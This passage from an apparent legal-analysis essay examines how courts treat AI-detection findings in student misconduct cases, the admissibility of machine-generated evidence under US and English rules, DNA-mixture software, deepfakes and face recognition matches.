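A university that accepts one detector's result as evidence needs a reason to disregard two others, and Lacombe hadn't given one. Marber did not hold that Turnitin's score was unreliable or that the other two results were correct; Newby's parents could have tried several detectors and kept only the favourable results.

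Adelphi argued that only its separate Code of Academic Integrity applied, which would have meant the student had no right to an adviser. Marber disagreed because the Code of Conduct covered student conduct in general and made no exception for academic cases. Many universities have similar overlapping codes, and an accused student may be entitled to the protections in both.

Marber annulled the finding, cancelled the workshop and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newby had also asked for his tuition and fees back, but she denied every request she hadn't specifically granted. The ruling came from the Supreme Court of Nassau County, which despite its name is a state trial court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. Some press reports wrongly called it a federal ruling.

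### Harris v. Adams

Public schools and universities must also satisfy the US Constitution. The leading case is *Goss v. Lopez* (1975). Officials in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended several pupils for up to ten days without a hearing, and the US Supreme Court held by five to four that a state can't take away a pupil's public education without some minimum procedure. For a suspension of ten days or less, the school must tell the pupil what the accusation is, explain the evidence if the pupil denies it, and listen to the pupil's side. A conversation minutes after the incident can be enough. The court did not require lawyers or cross-examination for short suspensions, though it said longer ones might call for more formal procedures. *Goss* is of little use to a pupil who complains that the school's evidence was weak.

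In September 2024, the parents of a pupil known in court as RNH, who attended Hingham High School in Massachusetts, relied on the same constitutional right. For a history class, RNH and a partner had written the script of a short documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Turnitin flagged parts of the script as AI-generated.

The teacher, Susan Petrie, then looked for other evidence. The document's revision history showed that the boys had pasted in large portions of the script. RNH had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while other students had spent seven to nine hours in theirs. The first footnote cited a book on basketball that doesn't exist, and the third cited another, supposedly by "Jane Doe". RNH admitted to the head of department, Andrew Hoey, that he had copied text from Grammarly, and in a later meeting he described the prompt he had used.

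The 52 minutes alone would not have proved much, because RNH's partner could have done most of the typing, or RNH could have written in another file. But neither possibility would explain the invented books, and the admission left little doubt.

RNH got zero on two of the project's six parts, had to start again on a new topic without his partner, and had to attend a Saturday detention. The school's honour society rejected him, then admitted him several months later. His grade for the year was a C-plus, and his parents wanted the court to raise it to a B and remove the detention from his record before he applied to university. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a judge can make before a full trial. To get one, they had to show, among other things, that they would probably win the case and that waiting would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair.

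A federal magistrate judge refused the injunction in November 2024 (Levenson, 2024, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). Levenson took the argument about harm seriously, because universities would see the lower grade long before any trial, but he thought the parents would probably lose. RNH had not been kept out of school for even a day, and his parents could cite no case giving pupils a constitutional right to a particular grade or to honour society membership. Levenson was willing to assume that the Constitution protected RNH's reputation, and he applied the *Goss* test on that basis. The school easily met the test because staff had shown RNH the Turnitin and revision results, heard his explanation and met his parents. Levenson quoted an earlier ruling that due process "does not guarantee satisfactory, or even correct, outcomes".

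The parents also argued that the punishment was so unfair that no procedure could justify it. Courts accept that argument only if officials' conduct "shocks the conscience", and Levenson found no wrongdoing. The school handbook did not mention AI, but it banned the unauthorised use of technology, and schools may in any case punish misconduct that no rule specifically describes. The parents claimed that nobody can plagiarise a chatbot because a chatbot isn't an author. Levenson replied that pupils can't copy out *Beowulf* or the Bible and present it as their own work, even though the authorship of both is obscure.

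The parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detectors, but Levenson didn't need to decide that, since everyone agreed that RNH had used AI. He describes all of Petrie's tools as identifying the use of AI, which is slightly imprecise because the revision history only records typing and pasting. This imprecision made no difference to RNH, but in a case where the student denied using AI, a judge who treated a revision record and a detector as the same kind of evidence could easily overrate the detector.

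### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but prohibited AI tools. Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School* reports that he took it remotely while travelling in Morocco and that he had once received a warning after an accusation over homework.

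Four faculty members graded the exam and suspected that Yang had used AI. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the answers seemed to them unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas that the course hadn't covered. It also reports that the graders put the questions to ChatGPT and found nearly identical examples and phrasing, including some exact matches. They also pointed to an acronym that didn't appear in the preparatory reading, according to a student newspaper article reprinted by Best of SNO. Yang, whose first language is Southern Min, told the newspaper that he used ChatGPT to check his grammar but had decided against using it for this exam.

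Yang received a much fuller hearing process than Newby. He submitted a 35-page defence and had an advocate at a formal hearing, where both sides questioned witnesses before a panel of five faculty members and students. The panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. It accepted that the graders could recognise AI writing, and cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. The university expelled him, and he lost his right to remain in the United States as a student.

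The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion on 2 February 2026. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *Court of Appeals Digest* (2026), the court ruled that the university had followed its own procedures and respected Yang's right to due process, and that substantial evidence supported the findings. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion.

Accounts of the detector's role conflict. Minding the Campus' opinion piece *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) claims that the hearing relied heavily on GPTZero. Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026), the fullest report of the appeal, states that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Yang complained on appeal that the panel had admitted an AI-probability score over his objection, so the panel had evidently seen a score,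 though its stated reasons did not depend on one. Experiments on anchoring suggest that the score could still have influenced some members.

During the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to challenge the graders' comparison by generating new ChatGPT answers. LCW reports that the chair stopped the attempt, explaining that the committee "does not create new evidence" at a hearing. That rule is reasonable for most evidence, but the university's own case relied partly on answers its staff had generated. If repeated attempts had produced quite different answers, the matches with Yang's exam would have been harder to dismiss as coincidence, whereas an honest student might also have used any stock phrases that kept recurring. The appeal court gave weight to the months Yang had to prepare, although he complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing.

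Yang also sued several university officials in federal court, asking for more than $4 million and his place on the programme. PacerMonitor's *Yang v. University of Minnesota* (2025) shows that he filed the suit on 8 January 2025 and that the judge refused a preliminary injunction two days later. The court dismissed the suit on 31 October, but reports differ on whether Yang can bring it again. LCW reports that the dismissal was "without prejudice", which allows him to refile. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed a substantive due process claim "with prejudice", which bars him from bringing that claim again.

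The judge probably treated the substantive claim, that the expulsion itself was arbitrary, differently from the procedural claim, that the hearing was unfair. The court thought the procedural claim was premature because Yang had not yet used all his remedies under Minnesota law, which would be a normal reason to dismiss a claim without prejudice. The Court of Appeals has since rejected Yang's procedural complaints, so a second federal suit would probably be difficult.

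He also sued one of the graders in state court and brought another state case over the university's handling of his data. He filed a complaint with Minnesota's Department of Human Rights alleging discrimination based on his national origin, according to Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion*. State of Minnesota's *Haishan Yang, Complainant vs. University of Minnesota, Respondent* describes a further complaint, in which he alleged that false statements had entered the record of his hearing and asked an administrative judge to fine the university and refer the matter for criminal charges. Some of the lawsuits were still open in February 2026, according to Brown.

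### Can graders make the same mistakes as a detector?

The obvious objection to the Yang decision is that the panel replaced fallible software with fallible human judgement. The experiment with urologists showed that subject experts can be poor at recognising AI writing, and a professor of health economics isn't necessarily any better. A university that buys a detector can ask for its false positive rate, but it rarely has such a figure for its own staff.

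The graders had some advantages over a detector, because they gave specific reasons and Yang's advocate could question them. A panel can check whether an acronym came from outside the reading list, and Yang could try to show where he had learned it. Irrelevant sources are useful evidence for the same reason. The missing citations and inconsistent testimony seem to me a much weaker basis for expulsion, because a student short of time may omit citations, and someone defending himself in a second language may contradict himself.

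The comparison with ChatGPT's answers is the most important part of the evidence and the hardest to evaluate. Chatbots are trained on the same textbooks and articles that doctoral students read, so both may answer a standard exam question with the same example. The panel needed to know how closely other students' answers resembled ChatGPT's. Suppose 60% of AI-written answers would match ChatGPT's output as closely as Yang's did. If 20% of honest answers would also match that closely, the likelihood ratio is only 3. If 1% would, the ratio is 60, which makes the match stronger evidence than the flag in the earlier example. Graders can also unintentionally exaggerate the resemblance by generating several answers and presenting the closest one.

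Universities can fairly reply that they have always relied on academics to recognise work that isn't a student's own, including essays by paid ghostwriters, and rarely with a measured error rate. But this long practice doesn't show that the academics were usually right.

These rulings may also encourage university panels to leave the detector out of their reasons and cite the graders' impressions instead, which would make their decisions harder to overturn but no more accurate. If graders noted their concerns before seeing the AI report, as Grundy proposes, a court could at least check whether their impressions came first.

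### Yale and courts outside the United States

Thierry Rignol, a student on Yale's executive MBA programme, submitted a 30-page final exam in May 2024, when most of his classmates wrote closer to 20 pages. A teaching assistant suspected he had used AI, which the exam rules prohibited. Faculty ran the exam through a detector and found similarities with ChatGPT's answers, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. Yale maintains that Rignol ignored requests for his original documents. Ignoring such requests would be more suspicious than having no drafts, although a student may have other reasons for not handing over a file.

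The judge denied Rignol an injunction against his suspension. As in *Harris*, the judge decided only whether to grant relief before trial, and did not decide whether Rignol had used AI or whether Yale had treated him fairly.

In India, the law student Kaustubh Shakkarwar went to the Punjab and Haryana High Court in 2024 after O.P. Jindal Global University failed him over an exam answer it considered 88% AI-generated. The university then passed him, and the court closed the case without ruling on the detector. Settlements like this leave other students with no precedent to cite.

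A German court has come closer to accepting a judgement based on style. In November 2023 the administrative court in Munich refused to order a university to provisionally admit a master's applicant whose essay the university had rejected as AI-written. Software had flagged the essay, but examiners had also compared it with his essay from the previous year and with those of other applicants. The court accepted this as prima facie evidence, which under German law means that typical signs of cheating can prove a case unless the student shows a realistic alternative explanation. The comparison with other applicants is a useful control, but the rule still puts a heavy burden of explanation on a student who did write an unusually polished essay.

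Some students may find it hard to get a court to examine the finding. In *Griffith University v Tang* (2005), the High Court of Australia held that a doctoral student excluded for allegedly falsifying laboratory results could not use Queensland's judicial review statute. The majority thought the university had not made its decision "under an enactment", as the statute required. English courts hear some challenges but not others. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), which arose from a plagiarism finding, the Court of Appeal accepted that judges shouldn't decide what mark a student deserves, but it allowed a claim that the university had broken its own rules.

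### How deference affects the result

The courts considered whether each university had followed its own rules, not how much harm the penalty did. Newby won, though his penalty was only a workshop, because Adelphi had broken promises in its own code. Yang was expelled and lost his case because the Minnesota court found that the university had followed its procedures.

The legal basis for a challenge matters almost as much as the facts. If Adelphi had been a public university and Newby had relied only on *Goss*, he would probably have lost, because he knew the accusation, answered it in writing and was never suspended. In *Harris*, the parents' lawyer conceded that the school had broken no law or regulation on procedure, which left the parents with a constitutional test that very few school punishments fail. A detailed handbook therefore gives a student more to enforce than the Constitution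 does, which unfortunately also gives a cautious university a reason to promise less.

It is less clear how far judges should defer on whether a student used AI. The US Supreme Court has given two main reasons for restraint. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), about a medical student with poor clinical skills, it held that academic evaluations need less formal procedure than disciplinary decisions, because a hearing is a poor way to make them. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), it held that judges may override a genuinely academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms that the faculty can't have exercised professional judgement. The Minnesota Court of Appeals applied a similar test to Yang's expulsion.

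Deference makes sense for some of the university's decisions, because professors know better than judges how much trust a doctoral programme needs and whether an answer is good economics. But expertise in economics gives a grader no obvious advantage in deciding whether Yang used ChatGPT on a particular day, which is an ordinary question of fact. A court could defer to the university on the penalty and still look closely at the evidence of AI use. Deferring to a panel because it heard the witnesses makes sense in Yang's case, where there was a hearing, but hardly in Adelphi's, where the process was an exchange of emails.

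A student who wins on procedure has not shown that they wrote the essay. Suppose universities have found 100 students responsible, of whom 85 broke the rules and 15 didn't. If 20% of each group had a seriously unfair procedure, and all of those students sue and win, the winners are 17 guilty students and three innocent ones. So 85% of the winners broke the rules, the same share as in the whole group. Winning would be stronger evidence of innocence if unfair procedures were more common in innocent students' cases, which is plausible when the flaw is that the university ignored evidence in the student's favour.

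Court losses also differ in how much they show about the student's conduct. RNH lost after admitting that he had copied from Grammarly, so there is little doubt about what he did. Yang lost because a reasonable panel could have believed the graders, but a different reasonable panel might have cleared him. Neither ruling endorses a detector, and a university would be misreading both if it cited them to support a finding based on a score alone.

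Even a student who wins may wait a long time. Newby got his record cleared almost 14 months after Lacombe's notice, and he could stay at Adelphi in the meantime. An international student who loses their immigration status when expelled, as Yang did, might have to leave the country long before a court ruled.

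## When does a trial court admit a machine's finding as evidence?

A court that reviews a misconduct finding may never examine the software behind it, but at a trial a party can object to the jury seeing the software's output. The judge then decides whether the output is admissible. If it is, the jury decides its weight, which is how much it should count as evidence. A judge who admits the output has therefore not found that it is correct, and the jury is free to disregard it.

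Judges exclude some machine results because jurors may trust a number from a computer too much, and because nobody can cross-examine the computer.

### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a lie detector test based on his blood pressure. A federal appeals court in Washington refused because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists in its field. New York, California and a few other states still use versions of the *Frye* test. The outcome depends heavily on who counts as part of the field, because a method's developers will naturally accept it.

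Federal courts stopped using the *Frye* test in 1993, when the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The parents of two boys with birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and their experts' methods were not generally accepted. The Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested five factors, none of them decisive by itself: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it makes errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

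Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets the test for expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The judge must find the method reliable but need not find the expert's conclusion correct.

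An AI-text detector would satisfy some *Daubert* factors better than others. Researchers can test it on essays written before ChatGPT, and the best commercial products have very low false positive rates on such texts. But it would do badly on the factor concerning operating standards, because a company can change its model or threshold at any time. Rule 702's last requirement could also be an obstacle, since a low error rate on scientific abstracts doesn't show that the detector works on a teenager's history essay.

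Experts who rely on software have to be able to explain it. A memo in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes two examples. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's opinion partly because he couldn't explain how a program had scored the importance of certain patents. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The court entered the same question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different answer each time.

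### When nobody testifies for the machine

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If a lawyer offers a program's output without an expert, the judge may apply only Rule 901, which requires authentication, or proof that an item is what the lawyer claims it is. This is a much lower bar. The judge doesn't have to believe the proof, as long as a reasonable jury could. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a lawyer can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate electronic records with a written certificate instead of a live witness.

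*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little a court can require before admitting a machine's finding. A woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's house. She couldn't explain how AirTags work, but she had already mailed one to her brother as a test, and it had arrived. The federal appeals court accepted this as a sufficient foundation and upheld the defendant's convictions for delaying and embezzling mail. One successful test is very weak evidence of reliability, since a device that failed half the time would pass it half the time. AirTags are familiar and probably accurate enough for this purpose, but the same reasoning would admit evidence from a much less reliable device.

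A New York federal judge was stricter in *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case. Prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted and decrypted, with only a general certificate to support them. Defence experts thought that AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets and that someone had modified the data several times. The judge refused to admit them without more proof of their accuracy. The committee's memo approves of the concern but suggests the judge may have stretched the authentication rule, because no general federal rule requires evidence to be reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an online Texas Law Review essay, discusses the related criticism that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability.

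A party could therefore avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert witness. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of face recognition evidence from someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee tried to close this gap with a new rule. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), Rule 707 would have applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered that evidence had it come from a witness. The judge could then have admitted the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments" such as thermometers and scales.

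The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and the committee received more than 70 written comments.

Many of them objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that courts would start holding reliability hearings over ordinary surveillance footage and location data. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording is better because it distinguishes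 a camera that records a face from a program that identifies the face.

The Department of Justice argued in a letter that the existing rules were enough. That is hard to reconcile with *Gafford*, where those rules required almost nothing. Others thought the committee was acting too early, including the defence lawyers' association, NACDL (2026), which asked it to pause even though a stricter test would seem to help its members' clients. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

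Another objection to Rule 707 was cost. A reliability hearing needs people who understand the system, and a poor litigant may not be able to afford them. This objection has some force when the poor litigant offers the evidence. But the rule would help a defendant facing the government's software, because it would make the prosecution prove that the software is reliable. Without the rule, the defendant has to pay for an expert to show that it is unreliable. Makers of commercial tools may also refuse to reveal their methods and error rates, which is a reason to exclude a tool's results rather than admit them untested.

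Some commentators wanted Rule 707 to have its own standards. According to testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, judges would otherwise have to translate the language of human expertise into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". But the committee's memo said that separate standards would subject the same software to different tests depending on whether an expert testified about it.

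### The redraft and the October meeting

The committee considered the comments on 7 May 2026 and preferred a new version, which covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A party offering AI evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. The party would also have to give its opponent advance notice.

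The draft note to judges is more useful than the rule itself. Judges would consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. They would also consider whether the other side has access to the system and can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although an expert could overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate. The note also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

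A university could adopt most of this list as written, but few could show that anyone has validated their detector on students like their own.

The committee nevertheless decided in May not to publish the redraft. According to Furman's report, members first wanted technology experts to examine it and help them decide whether they needed a rule at all. National Law Review describes the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting, as sending the rule back in June, which is slightly misleading because the Advisory Committee had already held it back. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, included two other evidence rules but not 707.

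The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026 and, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts, struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. The firm describes the committee as apparently split and mentions no vote. In *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, Overley (2026) wrote on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft, and American judges must still assess machine evidence offered without an expert witness under the existing rules.

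### What DNA-mixture software measures

Courts have the most experience with programs that interpret mixed DNA, because an expert normally presents such evidence. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from three or four people, some of whom left only a few cells. At each tested location in the genome, a person has two genetic markers, which may be identical. In a mixture, different people's markers overlap, and some may not show up. Human analysts used to interpret such results by judgement and often disagreed.

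Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele consider many possible combinations of contributors' profiles and work out how well each one would explain the laboratory's measurements. They then compare two hypotheses. For a mixture of three people, the result might be:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect and two unknown people contributed ÷ probability of the same results if three unknown people contributed

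A ratio of a million means that the results are a million times more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they aren't necessarily a million to one. The ratio itself depends on the analyst's assumptions. The second hypothesis usually involves people unrelated to the suspect, so a high ratio may not exclude the suspect's brother. Even a correct match doesn't show when or how the DNA got onto the gun.

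### How courts tested it

Laboratories validate these programs by testing them on mixtures of DNA from known people in known proportions. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted that the method was established for some mixtures of up to three people, provided the person in question had contributed at least 20% of the intact DNA. The council wanted more independent studies before courts relied on the programs for harder cases.

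That limit mattered in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Police found a pistol in the house where Daniel Gissantaner lived. He had a criminal record and could not legally own a gun. STRmix linked him to the pistol with a likelihood ratio of 49 million, although it estimated that he had contributed only 7% of the DNA in a three-person mixture. A federal judge in Michigan excluded the result in 2019, but an appeals court reversed her decision in 2021.

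The appeal court considered the *Daubert* factors. Scientists had tested STRmix and published many studies of it, and dozens of laboratories used it. In one study, researchers compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed, and STRmix wrongly favoured inclusion about 1% of the time. Most of those errors had low likelihood ratios, which is important because a 1% error rate would be a poor basis for a ratio of 49 million if the errors were spread evenly. The court left the remaining criticisms for cross-examination.

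Other courts have excluded results because of how a particular laboratory used the software. In 2016 a New York judge excluded STRmix evidence against Oral Hillary, whom prosecutors accused of murdering a 12-year-old boy, because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. Another program, TrueAllele, had not found useful support for a match in the same evidence. The judge tried the case without a jury and acquitted Hillary. The disagreement doesn't show which program was wrong, but a court that saw only one result would not have known about it.

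In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that the trial judge should not have admitted results from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program built by New York City's own laboratory, without first holding a *Frye* hearing. Approval from the program's developers, or from bodies that had seen little of how it worked, could not replace acceptance by the wider scientific community. The court upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough. Two years later, in *People v. Wakefield*, the same court accepted TrueAllele as generally reliable, although its developer had taken part in much of the research on it.

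### Access to the source code

Defendants have also asked to inspect the programs' source code. Companies reply that the code is a trade secret and that tests on known samples are a better guide to accuracy. In 2015, a California appeal court sided with the company behind TrueAllele because the defendant had not shown that he needed the code.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered that the defence be given access to TrueAllele's source code under conditions that would protect the maker's secrets. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, and the maker estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still thought the defence should be able to examine the code before a judge decided whether the program was reliable.

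The city laboratory's program is the best argument for giving the defence access to a program's code. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the Advisory Committee, ordered the laboratory to give its code to the defence in a federal case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found that the program discarded some data in a way that the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference. Tests on known samples might never have revealed the discarded data, because a program can give plausible answers without using the method its makers describe.

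Code would be less informative for AI-text detectors that learned from examples, because nobody wrote out the features they use. An accused person would learn more by running the same version of the detector on texts of known origin. Independent researchers also need access to the detector, and the draft note to Rule 707 mentions research licences as one way to provide it.

### Deepfakes in court

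A deepfake is a realistic recording or image that AI has fabricated. In the best-known court case so far, *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, the judge relied on her own observations rather than a deepfake detector. The plaintiffs had given the California court videos of supposed witnesses. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) reports that the judge noticed the speakers were monotone and robotic and that their mouths didn't match their words. She dismissed the case permanently. She also had "lingering suspicions" about other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to have them examined.

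Her approach worked because the fakes were crude. Better fakes would not have such obvious faults, and a judge who relies on what she sees could also reject a genuine video of a nervous person with a bad internet connection.

Canadian judges have faced the opposite problem, in which a party calls a genuine recording a deepfake. In *R. v. Flett*, the accused wanted the court to exclude Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun unless the prosecution proved the videos were real. The judge dismissed this as raising the "spectre of AI" without evidence, and noted that witnesses had described the accused as looking the same when arrested. In *R. v. Medow* and *Head v. John Doe*, courts also relied on surrounding facts to assess whether recordings were genuine.

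The Advisory Committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for disputes over whether an item is an AI fabrication. A party who claims that it is would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If the party did so, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than authentication normally requires.

The draft doesn't specify whether a detector's flag would be enough at the first step. If it were, detectors with high false positive rates could force people to defend a lot of genuine evidence. As with essays, most flags from even a fairly accurate detector would be wrong if fakes were rare among the videos it checked. A judge should at least want to know the detector's error rate on recordings of similar quality, since phones and messaging apps compress videos, which may remove the traces the detector relies on.

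The committee doesn't think Rule 901(c) is needed yet. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure counts challenges, so it doesn't include fakes that went unnoticed. At the Boston meeting, representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned that recordings would become harder to authenticate. Their companies make software that can generate such recordings, so they know the subject well, but they may also prefer courts to treat the problem as one of evidence rather than of their products.

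### AI-written filings

Judges have punished many lawyers for submitting documents that a chatbot helped to write, usually without needing a detector. In *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), a federal judge in Colorado found nearly 30 defective citations in a brief, some of them to cases that don't exist. When she asked the lawyer whether he had used AI, he admitted it. She fined him and a colleague $3,000 each.

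In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court considered the conduct of a barrister who had cited five imaginary cases and denied using AI to write the document. The court reasoned that she had either invented the cases deliberately or lied about using AI. Either would have been a contempt of court, so it didn't have to decide which was true. But it chose not to start contempt proceedings and referred her to her regulator.

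A lawyer who cites a non-existent case has broken a duty to the court whether or not a chatbot invented it, so nobody has to prove that the lawyer used AI. A university usually does have to prove that a student used AI, because that may be the whole offence.

An expert witness's computer records can provide that kind of proof. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer 3M hired after a fatal explosion in Houston. The other side's lawyers found leftover ChatGPT output among 14,000 pages of documents. The engineer then handed over about 350 pages of his chat history, including a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault", and admitted using ChatGPT extensively. The jury heard about this and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M. Nobody can tell how much the chats affected the verdict, but they were far better evidence than a detector's percentage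 because they showed what he had asked for.

Courts have not settled when one side may demand such records. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts as part of her method, but the order is on hold while another judge reviews it.

### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on a document it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing that requirement in 1997 because it had become hard to satisfy for complicated networks. It also thought that most computer errors were easy to notice or came from mistakes in the data people had entered. Parliament repealed the requirement, and the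 courts then relied on an older presumption about mechanical devices.

The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches as independent businesses, began to see shortfalls in their accounts that they couldn't explain. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

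Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her defence argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more information about its problems. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

Because of the presumption, people like Misra needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked. That evidence was almost impossible to get because the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error records. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

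The presumption probably wasn't the main cause of the scandal. The Post Office failed in its duty to disclose material that might have helped the defence. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, some to avoid prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. But the presumption made the failure to disclose much more damaging, because defendants couldn't challenge the computer evidence without the records the Post Office was withholding.

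The presumption that the software ran properly doesn't settle whether a detector's finding is correct. Horizon's false shortfalls came from malfunctioning software, but a detector can work as its makers intended and still flag an innocent person. The court therefore also needs to know how often the detector's findings are wrong.

Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the sub-postmasters, and several computer scientists have proposed a reform in two stages. The party relying on a computer would first disclose the computer's known errors, software changes and security checks. If those records raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the computer was reliable enough for the purpose. The accused would therefore have the records before they had to identify a fault.

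The Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the presumption between January and April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. The ministry wanted to address software-generated evidence without slowing down every case that involves a text message or digital photograph. It suggested exempting such routine material and breath-test readings from any new rule.

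## What may police do with a face recognition match?

Prosecutors seldom show a jury a face recognition match, so the rules about evidence at trial rarely apply to matches. Police use them earlier, to decide whom to investigate and arrest. When police seek an arrest warrant, a judge reads the detective's sworn account without hearing from the suspect. Most legal disputes about matches are therefore about what police must find out before an arrest and what they must tell the judge.

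### How a search picks a face

An investigator starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every photo in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It lists the highest-scoring photos in order. Some systems list only photos that score above a threshold, while others always return a fixed number of candidates, even if none is a close match.

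The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs a face recognition system that at its peak in 2021 gave more than 260 agencies access to tens of millions of mugshots and driving licence photos, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. If the culprit's photo isn't in the database, every candidate on the list is innocent, but the system still ranks one of them first. That person may look very like the culprit, because the system picked them from millions of faces. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also tends to include closer lookalikes.

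Suppose a database has one photo each of 10 million people, and the threshold is so strict that the software matches two different people only once in 100 million comparisons. Each search makes 10 million comparisons, so 1,000 searches produce about 100 false matches. Suppose also that the software finds the culprit 95% of the time if his photo is in the database. The table shows the results of 1,000 searches for different crimes.

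| Searches in which the culprit is in the database | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 475 | 100 | 17% |
| 10% | 95 | 100 | 51% |

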